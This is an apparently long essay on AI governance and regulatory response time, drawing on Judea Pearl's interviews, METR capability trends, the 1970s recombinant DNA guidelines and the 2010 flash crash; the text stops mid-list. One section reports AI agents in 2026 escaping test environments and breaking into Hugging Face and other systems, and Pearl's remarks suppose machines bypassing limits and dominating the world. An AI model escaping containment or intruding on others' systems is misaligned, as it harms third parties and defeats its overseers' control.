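# Can committees and regulatory bodies keep pace with the governance of advanced AI?

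## Pearl's doubt and what keeping pace would mean

AI governance is the laws, technical standards, public institutions and voluntary commitments through which governments and companies try to control how people build and use artificial intelligence. Much of it now concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. A few companies train these models and release new ones every few months, while a statute commonly takes years to write and longer to come into force. Lawyers and engineers were arguing about that mismatch long before the current systems existed. Some of the people who know AI best also doubt that anyone knows how to control more powerful future systems, however much time lawmakers have.

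### Pearl's exchange with Mackenzie

Judea Pearl is among those who doubt that regulators can keep pace with advanced AI. He is a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, and won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for methods that let machines reason under uncertainty. Science journalist Dana Mackenzie, who wrote *The Book of Why* with Pearl, interviewed him for the September issue of *Amstat News*, the magazine of the American Statistical Association. In *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality* (Mackenzie, 2023), he asked Pearl, "So are you pessimistic now about giving AIs human-compatible ethics fast enough?" Pearl answered that people were welcome to set up a regulatory committee, but added, "I don't know what that committee will do."

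Pearl was talking about general AI, machines far beyond human ability. A few minutes earlier, he had said of the chatbots of 2023 that "some regulation is needed" to keep them from people who would misuse them. He thought ChatGPT was already dangerous because dictators or greedy businesses could use it to distort information and control part of a population. But for general AI, he said, people lack even the metaphors for understanding how dangerous such machines would be and what controlling them would take. He compared them to teenagers, who think faster than their parents. Society takes its chances with teenagers, and education usually works, but these machines would be a hundred million times faster, and he did not know "how to even begin to speak about how to control it."

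Mackenzie then reminded Pearl of an idea from their book. A machine that understands cause and effect could acquire something like regret by comparing what happened with what would have happened if it had acted differently. Pearl expected engineers to eventually build regret and responsibility into general AI. But he thought the machine might still decide to dominate the world, however well its designers programmed the safeguards. The question about pessimism and the remark about the committee came next.

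Pearl's doubt is mainly about knowledge. On his account, a committee could meet tomorrow with unlimited authority and still have no remedy to order. The words "fast enough" are Mackenzie's, and Pearl did not take them up. He is troubled by how fast the machines are changing, and said that history had never seen such an acceleration in the speed of evolution, but he did not complain about slow legislatures. The more common worry about AI governance assumes that officials could write a sensible rule if they had the time. The difference matters because quicker procedure does little for a regulator that has no idea what to require, while a regulator whose rules arrive three years late would gain little from more research.

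Pearl has since restated the knowledge problem more than once. In Globes' *At 88, the father of AI worries about his grandchildren*, an interview from September 2024, he rejected the idea that designers could give AI fixed rules against harming people, as in Isaac Asimov's stories, saying the machine "will bypass all limitations." In January 2026, he told the podcaster Sam Harris in Making Sense's *AI and the New Face of Antisemitism* (2026) that he could not imagine a design that would ensure such a system's alignment with human survival. He also dismissed the percentages that company leaders attach to the risk of catastrophe, because nobody has a tool for predicting whether people can control such a system. In The Peterman Pod's *Turing Award Winner*, he explained why he doubts that they can. He said a machine with general intelligence would need a child's curiosity, which he describes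 as an urge to control its surroundings, including people, so designers could not build general intelligence without losing control of it. None of these remarks is about regulators, so the sentence from 2023 remains his fullest comment on the committee.

A public body can forbid someone to build a machine, demand test results, or make a company report accidents without knowing how to control the machine. Regulators often order a halt first and work out the cause afterwards. This only partly answers Pearl's doubt, because somebody must eventually decide what evidence would justify lifting the halt, and that decision requires the knowledge Pearl thinks is missing.

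### Who can order what

Pearl's phrase, "a committee to regulate it", also lumps together bodies with very different powers. An advisory body, such as a royal commission or an expert institute, can study and recommend. It can start quickly, often without a new law, but its recommendations are not binding. A regulator is a public body that can set rules, inspect, and penalise or block, but only with the powers a statute gives it. The US Food and Drug Administration, for instance, can keep a medicine off the market. The legislature writes those statutes and can create a regulator where none exists. It has the widest authority of the three but usually the least technical staff, and it has to divide its attention between AI and every other national issue.

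A warning normally takes a long time to become an enforced rule. Someone notices a hazard, or an accident makes it obvious. Experts study it and report. Legislators draft and amend a bill. If it passes, the new law names a regulator, which must then find money and staff and write the detailed rules that the statute left open. In the United States, an agency ordinarily publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments, publishes a final version and waits at least thirty days before the rule binds anyone; large rules take far longer than that minimum. Companies often get a further transition period. Inspectors can find violations only after all these steps, and a company can then challenge its fine in court.

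Governments can act faster in some circumstances. A regulator that already has the power can issue an emergency order within days. A disaster can also help pass a bill that has already been drafted. Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the American drug industry since 1959, and his bill was in trouble when the public learned in 1962 that the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects. Congress passed a strengthened version that October, within months of the scandal but after years of groundwork.

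A useful measure is response time, the time from a clear warning or triggering event to the first binding rule or order. Speeches, reports and pledges do not count. The measure depends on deciding which warning was clear, so people can shift the starting date to praise or condemn an institution.

### The pacing problem, and two complications

Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, did much to give the name "pacing problem" to the common worry that technology changes faster than the laws and institutions meant to govern it. In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011), he argued that legislators tend to write statutes as though current technology would stay as it is, and that the institutions that might update those statutes have become slower. Legislatures deadlock, and agencies face more demands for analysis and more court review before they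 can finish a rule. Part of the gap therefore comes from the institutions themselves, and would exist even if engineers worked at the pace of fifty years ago.

Acting sooner would not solve the whole problem, for reasons David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). The Collingridge dilemma is that people can easily change a technology early in its life, but do not yet know what its effects will be. By the time they know, industries, habits and investments have grown up around it, and change has become slow and expensive. One of his examples is a British royal commission on the motor car, early in the twentieth century, which thought the most serious problem was the dust that cars threw up from untarred roads. The commission was early enough to act, but it could not foresee the traffic deaths, the smog or the suburbs.

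The dilemma, read alongside Pearl's remark, shows how the two worries are connected. A body that hurries acts on less evidence, and one that waits may find that companies and their customers have come to depend on what it wants to restrict. Collingridge still thought control was possible. He argued that because forecasts are poor, people should favour decisions they can easily reverse, watch for signs of error, and keep the means of correction ready. For AI, this advice supports measures such as reporting duties, licences that expire, and rules that a regulator can revise without a new statute. It helps less with Pearl's second danger, because nobody could correct the mistake if a machine had escaped human control.

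Lyria Bennett Moses, an Australian legal scholar, objects to the picture of a race. In *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007) and later papers she points out that most law does not need to change when a technology does. Fraud by email is fraud, and a contract made online is a contract. Law also comes before technology in many cases, since patents, safety codes and government purchasing shape what engineers build. When people say that law has fallen behind, she finds that they mean one of several different things:

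- A new practice may call for a new rule, because nothing in existing law forbids, limits or supports it.
- It may be unclear how an existing rule applies. A statute against trespass on land leaves room for argument about a drone ten metres above it.
- An existing rule may cover too much or too little. A requirement that the driver keep hold of the wheel, written to stop carelessness, would ban a driverless car by accident.
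- A rule may be obsolete, because the conduct it deals with has disappeared or the reason for it has gone.

A court or a regulator's guidance can settle an uncertainty in the law, but usually only a legislature can fill a true gap. Suppose an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, breaks into a computer that nobody told it to attack. The main American hacking statute punishes anyone who intentionally gains access to a computer without authorisation, and it is hard to say whose intention that would be. Speeding up Congress would help only if Congress should be the body that settles this uncertainty.

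Her objection is a good answer to the slogan that law always trails technology. It also rules out the naive idea that keeping pace means changing the law as often as the models change, since a sound rule about testing could outlast twenty generations of models. But frontier AI still has a pacing problem, because several of the measures under debate, such as compulsory tests before a model's release, belong to the first item on her list. Where a new duty is needed and no existing body can impose it, the duty does not exist until new law is passed.

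### How fast the technology is moving

The speed of AI progress is hard to measure. The best-known measure is the time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models and has relied on their developers for access. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it has a 50 per cent chance of completing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, it takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. It then runs a model on each task six times and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to task length. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

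A two-hour horizon therefore does not mean that the model works unattended for two hours or has an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5, whose horizon is about two hours and seventeen minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks between ninety minutes and three hours long, always failed on another third, and succeeded only some of the time on the rest.

According to METR (2026), the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The pace has since quickened, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in November. The leading models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks.

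If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* months. The table compares the two rates.

| Time elapsed | Growth if horizons double every 3.6 months | Growth if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.2 times | 1.5 times |
| 12 months | 10 times | 3.3 times |
| 24 months | 100 times | 11 times |
| 36 months | 1,000 times | 35 times |

From 27 hours, a tenfold rise would mean tasks of 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, and a hundredfold rise would mean tasks that take a person more than a year. By the same formula, if the doubling time shortens, an institution must shorten its response time in the same proportion to face no more growth between warning and rule than before. A body that could take two years under the old trend would have just over twelve months under the new one.

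All of this depends on the rate continuing, and nobody knows whether it will. The rate looks fairly solid as a description of the recent past. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. If the 3.6-month doubling time were wrong by that much, annual growth would be between eight and thirteen times instead of ten. The horizons themselves were much less certain. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The analysis could not test whether stronger professionals had attempted the harder tasks, which might also affect the doubling time.

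Equal multiples of human time are not equal steps in difficulty, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming a straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for the models hardly rose between two and thirty minutes, so going from three minutes to thirty was much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours. Outside that range, the relation was close to a straight line. The correction therefore matters more for the early part of the trend than for today's models, whose horizons are well beyond thirty minutes.

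More importantly, the time horizon does not measure danger. The tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, and METR found that models do worse on messier work. Horizons in other fields follow similar trends but from very different starting points, so a health ministry can learn little about biological weapons from a figure for software. A model that fails half the time would be useless for some harmful purposes but good enough for others, such as an attack that the user can repeat until it works. Harm also depends on what the model tends to do when nobody is watching, who can get hold of it, what safeguards surround it, and how well the potential victims have protected themselves, none of which a test of ability measures. No particular horizon marks the point at which a model becomes dangerous, but the horizon does give a rough idea of how different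 models will be by the time a rule takes effect from the ones its drafters had in mind.

Even evaluators have trouble keeping up. METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, and it does not get to every important one. In May 2026 it warned that results above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks, which is part of why the November figures use new tasks. A regulator that wanted to write a time horizon into law would have to keep replacing the test.

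### Three tests

Keeping pace, then, cannot mean writing a new rule for each new model. We can more usefully ask three questions of any body that tries to govern a fast-moving technology.

Whether a regulatory body acted in time depends partly on how quickly it responded and partly on whether its rule came before serious harm, or at least before the technology had become hard to change.

One test is whether a body knew what to do. A body passes if it identified the real hazard and had grounds for thinking that its remedy would work on the technology as it stood when the rule took effect. Pearl's doubt concerns this test.

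Another test is whether the body could compel compliance, meaning that someone had to obey and that the body could detect and punish violations. Soft law, the codes, standards and pledges that guide conduct without being directly enforceable, often does well on timing but badly on this test. Marchant and other writers on the pacing problem have recommended it for its speed.

Success on two of these does not make up for failure on the third. On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed and killed 189 people after an automatic system repeatedly pushed its nose down. Nine days later, the US Federal Aviation Administration issued an emergency directive that required American operators to add instructions for pilots to the flight manual. Hardly any AI regulator could act that quickly, and the directive was binding, but the agency was wrong to think new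 instructions would be enough. On 10 March 2019, a second 737 MAX, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed and killed 157 people, and the agency grounded the aircraft three days later.

The same questions apply to a group of molecular biologists in the 1970s, a financial regulator after a stock-market crash that lasted minutes, and the governments now trying to deal with frontier models.

### The Hugging Face incident

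Those governments can all be timed from the same event in 2026. In July, OpenAI was testing models internally when they left their isolated environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for developers around the world. OpenAI disclosed the incident, and METR published an independent investigation of how the agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together. By October, Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, had disclosed that its own agents had also escaped from test environments and hacked other systems.

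The incident fits neither of the dangers Pearl described in 2023, which were a dictator or greedy business misusing a product and a machine a million times more powerful than people. It happened during testing, so a law that applies only when a company releases a model would not have covered it. The European Union, California and the United States federal government each had to respond with the powers they had at the time.

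## Recombinant DNA in the 1970s: a committee that worked

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from unrelated species, making what they call recombinant DNA, and to copy it inside bacteria. They used an enzyme to cut up the DNA of one organism, such as a toad, and to cut open a plasmid, a small loop of DNA that bacteria carry in addition to their chromosomes. The pieces joined in a test tube, and a bacterium that took up the new loop copied the foreign DNA every time it divided. The usual host was a laboratory strain of *Escherichia coli*, a species that also lives in the human gut. Nobody knew what would happen if such a bacterium escaped with a gene for a toxin or part of a cancer virus.

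### The call for a halt

The first objections to gene splicing came from other biologists. In 1971, Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to combine bacterial genes with those of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and put the hybrid into *E. coli*. Robert Pollack of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory telephoned to warn him against putting such genes into a bacterium that grows in people, and Berg postponed that part of the work. In June 1973, Herbert Boyer told a conference in New Hampshire how a new enzyme made the splicing easy. The participants asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and the Academy gave the task to Berg. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) is an account of these events by a later director of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), who issued its rules on gene splicing.

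Berg and ten colleagues released their answer, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, on 18 July 1974. They asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and linking DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. They also asked NIH, the main public funder of American medical research, to set up a committee to write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early in 1975. They acknowledged that they were worried about "potential rather than demonstrated risk." Many scientists protested and the request had no legal force, but everyone observed the halt, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

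### From Asilomar to the guidelines

The meeting took place from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast. About 150 people attended, nearly all molecular biologists, with sixteen journalists and a few lawyers. They argued over how strict the rules should be and whose research would suffer. Sydney Brenner, a British delegate, won support for using bacteria and plasmids too weak to survive outside a laboratory. On the third evening, the lawyers talked about liability, and one suggested that the secretary of labor might end up controlling the research. Fredrickson recalls that this made the scientists more determined to finish the job themselves. The organisers wrote a statement overnight, and the participants approved it the next day by a show of hands, with four or five against, including James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter.

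*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) recommended that most work resume behind barriers that matched the estimated risk of each experiment. It advised researchers to start with strict precautions, relax them as evidence came in, and postpone a few experiments, such as copying the genes of highly dangerous microbes.

NIH had already created its Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) in October 1974. The committee first met the day after Asilomar ended and proposed using the conference's recommendations until it could write its own, and NIH agreed. NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976) gives the dates of what followed. A first full draft in July 1975 drew many critical letters, most complaining that it was too lax. In December, the committee compared three drafts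 and voted on them item by item. After public hearings and another round of questions to the committee, Fredrickson released the final guidelines on 23 June 1976. NIH (1976) announced that they took effect the same day for its own laboratories and everyone it funded.

The guidelines came just over 23 months after the letter's release. The interim rules came after about seven months, but Berg and colleagues had offered those as a guide for individual scientists, so June 1976 is the safer date for a binding rule. Counting from the New Hampshire conference adds another year. By any of these measures, the rules came before any known injury, and the voluntary halt covered the experiments that worried people most until the interim rules replaced it. Fredrickson saved some months by issuing the guidelines before NIH had finished the environmental review that federal law ordinarily required first,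 because he judged that an escape was more likely without rules than with them.

### Matching the experiment to the laboratory

The guidelines assigned each permitted experiment a level of physical containment, from P1 to P4, and usually a level of biological containment, from EK1 to EK3. Talbot, an NIH official, described the system in 1983 in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*. A P1 laboratory was like any hospital laboratory where technicians grow bacteria from patients. P2 added safety cabinets for some operations, and P3 required air to flow inward through the whole room. In a P4 laboratory, scientists worked through glove ports in airtight cabinets.

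Biological containment depended on the organism. The lowest level, EK1, required *E. coli* K-12, a harmless laboratory strain that does not usually settle in the gut, with certain plasmids or viruses to carry the foreign DNA. For EK2, scientists had to weaken the bacteria or the carriers further, for instance by making the bacteria need a nutrient found only in the laboratory. Laboratory tests had to show that no more than about one in a hundred million bacteria would preserve the inserted DNA outside the laboratory. EK3 required further tests in animals.

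The most tightly controlled permitted experiments included "shotgun" experiments, in which a researcher broke up all of an organism's DNA and inserted the fragments at random. *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) sets out the requirements, some of which appear here.

| Source of the DNA fragments | Physical level | Biological level |
|---|---|---|
| Humans, monkeys and other primates | P4, or P3 with EK3 | EK2, or EK3 with P3 |
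| Birds | P3 | EK2 |
| Frogs and other cold-blooded vertebrates | P2 | EK2 |
| Harmless bacteria that swap genes with *E. coli* in nature | P1 | EK1 |

Primate DNA ranked highest because its genes might work in people and the tissue might carry undetected viruses that infect people. In practice, a researcher who wanted to search human DNA this way needed one of the country's few P4 laboratories, since nobody had yet submitted an EK3 strain for approval. The Asilomar participants would have allowed the work in a laboratory closer to P3. The guidelines allowed the researcher to move to P2 and EK1 after isolating the fragment of interest and showing that it was free of harmful genes. They also banned some experiments, including any release of altered organisms into the environment.

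The RAC also judged individual cases. It examined the data on each crippled strain before the NIH director certified it, and by January 1977 it had approved one *E. coli* strain with either of two plasmids, plus one virus. Each university needed its own biohazard committee to check its laboratories. The RAC was advisory, but NIH could make its advice a condition of a grant.

The evidence soon pointed towards looser rules. In June 1977, experts at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, agreed that inserting foreign DNA could not make K-12 cause disease. NIH then published drafts, held hearings and sent a 136-page proposal to more than 2,500 people. It did not issue the revision until December 1978, so researchers worked under unnecessarily strict rules for eighteen months after the workshop. The new version lowered most containment levels and exempted some experiments. It also let anyone propose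 a change, which the RAC would debate in public after at least thirty days' notice. Under this procedure, NIH amended the rules about every three months, far faster than Congress could have amended a statute.

By 1983, laboratories had made millions of copies of recombinant molecules without a demonstrated injury. This doesn't prove that the guidelines prevented one, since the same evidence suggested that scientists had overestimated the danger. Fredrickson thought it unfair to judge Asilomar by later safety data, because nobody there had them. The committee does better on the test of knowing what to do if we judge it by what it could reasonably order at the time. It knew how to keep microbes inside a building even though it didn't know how dangerous the experiments were, and it was ready to change its mind.

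### The Cambridge review board

The scientists' plan left out the people who lived near the laboratories. Harvard University wanted to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and the city council held its first hearing on the day NIH released the guidelines. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, warned of "monsters." Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported that the council voted 5–4 on 7 July 1976 for a three-month halt to P3 and P4 work, though Talbot puts the halt at six months. The council also appointed a review board of residents with no prior knowledge of recombinant DNA, including a nurse, a social worker, an engineer and a former mayor who sold heating oil.

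The board heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. In January 1977, it unanimously recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with a few additions, such as putting laboratory technicians on the biohazard committees and giving workers safety training. The council adopted nearly all of this in February, with Vellucci voting in favour. George Wald and Matthew Meselson, Harvard professors on opposite sides of the dispute, both praised the board. Its conclusions were close to those of the experts, but its work gave Cambridge a local law that applied regardless of who funded the research, which NIH could not provide.

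### Why the system worked

The committee's main remedy was physical containment, and Singer pointed out that the equipment and facilities for it were "not new", because laboratories had long used them to handle known diseases. Pearl's worry that a committee would not know what to do applied less here, since air locks and sealed cabinets contain a microbe whether or not anyone understands its genes.

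The field was also small. The organisers could invite most of its leading figures to one conference centre, and those people reviewed one another's grants and papers. Biologists published their results to claim credit, so a banned experiment would have been hard to keep secret and, if kept secret, would have earned them little credit. Katja Grace's case study of the conference lists the size of the field and commercial involvement among the factors to consider. In 1975 there was little commercial involvement, and Berg and colleagues could still write that the technique had no practical application.

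NIH could enforce its guidelines through the public money it gave out. It sent them to about 25,000 grantees and contractors, and a university that ignored them risked losing its funding. NIH used this power in 1981, when it took grant money away from Martin Cline, a University of California doctor who had put recombinant DNA into two patients abroad without permission.

### Companies, critics and gene therapy

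NIH had no such hold over companies it did not fund. The original guidelines applied only to research it supported, as the Congressional Research Service (1982) noted, although other federal agencies adopted them. Members of Congress introduced sixteen bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, but none reached the floor of either chamber. In 1980, NIH instead opened a voluntary scheme for companies to submit their work. By 1983, 51 companies had registered their safety committees, and some had sought approval to make insulin, growth hormone and interferon in large volumes. That was impressive participation, but NIH could not punish a company for staying away, so the system fails the test of compelling private industry to comply, except in places like Cambridge.

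Some critics thought the scientists had asked the wrong questions. At Asilomar, the activist group Science for the People circulated a letter arguing that molecular biologists could not regulate the field wisely on their own and that the halt should continue until the public had a say. The conference never formally discussed the letter. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) draws on later critics such as the historian Ben Hurlbut, who argued that the public should help decide what a technology is for, rather than leave that decision to people who may profit from it. On this view, the participants narrowed the subject to laboratory safety and left out questions of ownership, ethics and social effects. Berg himself thought the conference succeeded because it kept to plausible risks that experts could address. Both accounts may be right. A narrow agenda let the scientists reach agreement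 in four days, but containment did little to address the commercial and ethical objections that people raised to genetically modified food in the 1990s.

From the late 1980s, the RAC also reviewed gene therapy, in which doctors put genes into patients. Containment had protected people outside the laboratory, but these patients depended on doctors to report harm from their own experiments. The RAC's work on gene therapy overlapped with that of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has legal authority over such trials. NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research* (1996) proposed abolishing the committee and leaving approval to the FDA. NIH eventually kept the committee but gave up approving trials. In September 1999, eighteen-year-old Jesse Gelsinger died in a gene-therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. The FDA found serious breaches of the trial's safety rules. NIH learned that researchers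 running similar trials had not promptly reported most serious harms to it, although its guidelines required this.

NIH strengthened the RAC's oversight after Gelsinger's death, according to the medical writer Melinda Young. By 2018, the heads of NIH and the FDA considered the extra review unnecessary and proposed to end it. Wilson agreed in *The RAC Retires After a Job Well Done*, but he was not a neutral judge because he had directed the institute that ran the Gelsinger trial. In April 2019, NIH stopped reviewing individual gene-therapy trials and gave the committee a new name and a broader advisory role on emerging technologies (NIH 2019). Local committees, ethics boards and the FDA continued to review the trials. The public lost the RAC's open debates of selected trials, but NIH estimated that only about 20 per cent of trials had ever received such a review.

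### Asilomar as a model for AI

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, held a meeting on AI at Asilomar in January 2017, where researchers and business leaders produced 23 voluntary principles. In March 2023, the institute published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. In *We Worried About Human Extinction Before AI*, Michael Rogers compared the fears that followed with those he had reported from Asilomar for *Rolling Stone* in 1975. Biologists had paused some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974, but the leading AI companies did not pause training after the letter.

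Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, suggests that an approach like the one used for genetic engineering might suit AI that is widely accessible but very risky. For dangerous AI that requires large resources and physical equipment that inspectors could monitor, he prefers the approach used for nuclear technology. Since only a few companies can afford to train frontier models, those models seem closer to nuclear technology in his scheme, and the Asilomar approach would fit cheaper systems that many people can run.

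Blue and Hogan reject the comparison as a guide to policy. They point out that the biologists halted work to make time to write rules, whereas the AI group wrote its principles first and asked for a pause years later. They also object that both meetings were invitation-only, and argue that the AI version helps industry control its own regulation. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, concludes from several historical cases that self-policing by experts is never enough. The history of the RAC partly supports this, since the scientists' restraint lasted only months before NIH attached conditions to its grants.

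Even biologists have doubted that they could repeat Asilomar. At a meeting in 2000, several of the original organisers and a wider group of scholars agreed that the old model no longer fitted their field, because opinion had become polarised and commercial interests had grown. *The Asilomar 2025 conference, a pipe dream* (Bossu, 2025) reports that an anniversary conference in 2025 ended without a joint statement. AI already has the commercial interests that biology acquired later. Quartz's *What AI mavens can learn from a 1975 genetics conference* describes a field led by a handful of powerful companies and notes that OpenAI withheld details of how it trained GPT-4, partly for competitive reasons. A funding agency modelled on the NIH would have little leverage over companies that raise their own money, and it could not learn what they were doing from their published papers.

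## The 2010 flash crash: regulating machines that act faster than people

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has direct legal power over private firms, which the NIH does not. It approves the rules of American stock exchanges, and it can demand trading records and fine companies that break the rules. On 6 May 2010, it faced a crash in which computers did most of the trading and the worst was over in about twenty minutes.

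### Automated trading and the crash

A modern exchange is a computer that matches buy and sell orders. A pension fund selling a large holding usually uses a program that splits the order into small pieces to avoid pushing down the price. High-frequency traders run much faster programs that buy and sell within thousandths of a second and earn a tiny profit on each trade. Other firms, called arbitrageurs, buy an asset where its price is lower and sell it where its price is higher, so a fall in one market soon spreads to the others. The system works as long as somebody is willing to buy, but most of these firms can switch off their programs when prices look strange.

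By 2 p.m. on 6 May, worries about Greek debt had taken 161 points off the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of thirty large companies, according to SEC testimony to Congress. Shortly after 2:30, the fall became much steeper. The index dropped nearly 1,000 points before recovering to close 348 down, according to the law firm Kelley Drye's *SEC Approves Stock-By-Stock Circuit Breaker Rules* (2010). A Bloomberg report in InvestmentNews, *SEC approves halts for S&P 500 stocks after 10% swings* (2010), put the temporary loss at $862 billion in twenty minutes. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 levels. The exchanges cancelled all of those trades that evening, but trades below the 60 per cent threshold stood, so someone who had sold a $100 share for $41 did not get it back.

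The SEC investigated with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures (contracts to buy or sell something later at a price fixed now). Their joint staff report traced the crash to one order. At 2:32, a fund company, which Daly identifies in *The Telltale Trade* as Waddell & Reed, started a program to sell about $4.1 billion worth of E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index. The program was to sell 75,000 contracts in total, aiming for 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. High-frequency firms bought the contracts and were soon selling them to one another, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. Arbitrageurs then spread the fall to the stock market.

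At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. Buyers came back and the contract began to recover. No similar safeguard covered individual shares across all exchanges. The New York Stock Exchange could slow trading in a share under its own rules, but the other exchanges kept trading, and many share prices fell for several more minutes.

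People still dispute this explanation. The owner of the Chicago exchange objected that the fund company's order made up less than 9 per cent of trading while the program was running, and that more than half of it went through after prices had started rising. In 2015, American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with trying to push prices down that day by placing huge sell orders he meant to cancel. He later pleaded guilty to fraud and to this practice, known as spoofing. The staff report had not mentioned him, and nobody has settled how much he contributed. In *Crash Cart*, Chilton (2010), then a CFTC commissioner, had already concluded that "there was no one culprit."

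### How long each response took

The regulators' responses took between twelve days and fourteen years. The dates of the reports come from the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, and most of the other dates come from SEC documents.

| Response | Date | Time since the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary staff report | 18 May 2010 | 12 days |
| Circuit breakers for S&P 500 shares approved | 10 June 2010 | 5 weeks |
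| Final staff report | 30 September 2010 | Nearly 5 months |
| Price bands approved | 31 May 2012 | Nearly 25 months |
| Consolidated audit trail ordered | July 2012 | 26 months |
| Price bands fully in force | 12 May 2014 | 4 years |
| First share trades reported to the audit trail | 22 June 2020 | 10 years |
| Audit trail's customer database in operation | 31 May 2024 | 14 years |

The circuit breakers, which pause trading in a share after a sharp price move, came quickly because the SEC needed no new law. The exchanges and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry's watchdog, write trading rules and the SEC approves them. The SEC's chairman, Mary Schapiro, called their leaders together after the crash, and by late May the SEC (2010) had put their proposal out for public comment. The exchanges could also copy the market-wide circuit breakers they had developed since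 the crash of 1987, which the fall on 6 May was too small to set off. The SEC (2010) approved the new rule on a trial basis and allowed exchanges to start the next day. It extended the trial to about a thousand large companies and some funds in September, and to all other listed shares in June 2011.

The first binding rule came after the crash, but sixteen weeks before the staff finished explaining what caused it. The SEC could order a pause after an extreme price move without knowing who or what had moved the price.

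Letting the regulator see who was trading took far longer. In 2010, no single record showed orders across all the exchanges. The SEC proposed one within three weeks of the crash. According to the SEC's *Rule 613 (Consolidated Audit Trail)* (2017), the final rule required every order, change, cancellation and trade to be reported by 8 a.m. the next day, with a customer code and a timestamp in milliseconds or finer. The SEC left the exchanges to design the system together. They submitted a plan in September 2014 and replaced it five months later, and the SEC approved it in November 2016. The exchanges hired one company to build the system in 2017 and replaced it with FINRA in 2019. The industry association SIFMA's *Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT)* gives the later milestones.

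The audit trail's future is still uncertain. Its initial budget for 2025 was about $249 million, according to an SEC order. That year a federal appeals court struck down the SEC's funding arrangement, and InvestmentNews' *SEC moves to cut costs for Consolidated Audit Trail after court setback* (2025) reports that the commission then relaxed some requirements to save money. PolicyRisk's *SEC Approves New Fee Model for Stock Trade Audit Trail* notes that in 2026 the SEC asked the public how it should rethink the system. Unlike a trading pause, which needs one number for each share, the audit trail needs every firm to describe everything it does in the same format, and the firms have to agree on who pays.

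The SEC could also punish firms that neglected their own safeguards. In November 2010 it adopted a rule requiring brokers to check orders automatically against preset limits before sending them to an exchange. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the broker Knight Capital sent out millions of unintended orders, and the firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The SEC fined it $12 million for violating the rule the following year, after the losses had nearly destroyed the company.

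### How a price band works

Under the 2010 circuit breakers, a move of 10 per cent within five minutes paused trading in a share on every exchange for at least five minutes. If a share stood at $100, a trade at $90 set off the pause, but only after that trade had gone through, and one mistaken order could halt trading in a healthy company. The SEC's *Investor Bulletin* gives this as the reason for replacing the circuit breakers with price bands, known as "limit up-limit down".

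Price bands block the trade itself. A central computer takes the average price of a share over the previous five minutes as its reference price and sets a limit on either side. For most large companies the limits are 5 per cent away, and for most smaller ones 10 per cent, with wider limits at the start and end of the day. Moise and Flaherty (2017), in *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan and Associated Events*, set out the procedure. For a large company with a reference price of $100, it works like this:

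1. Trades can take place at any price from $95 to $105.
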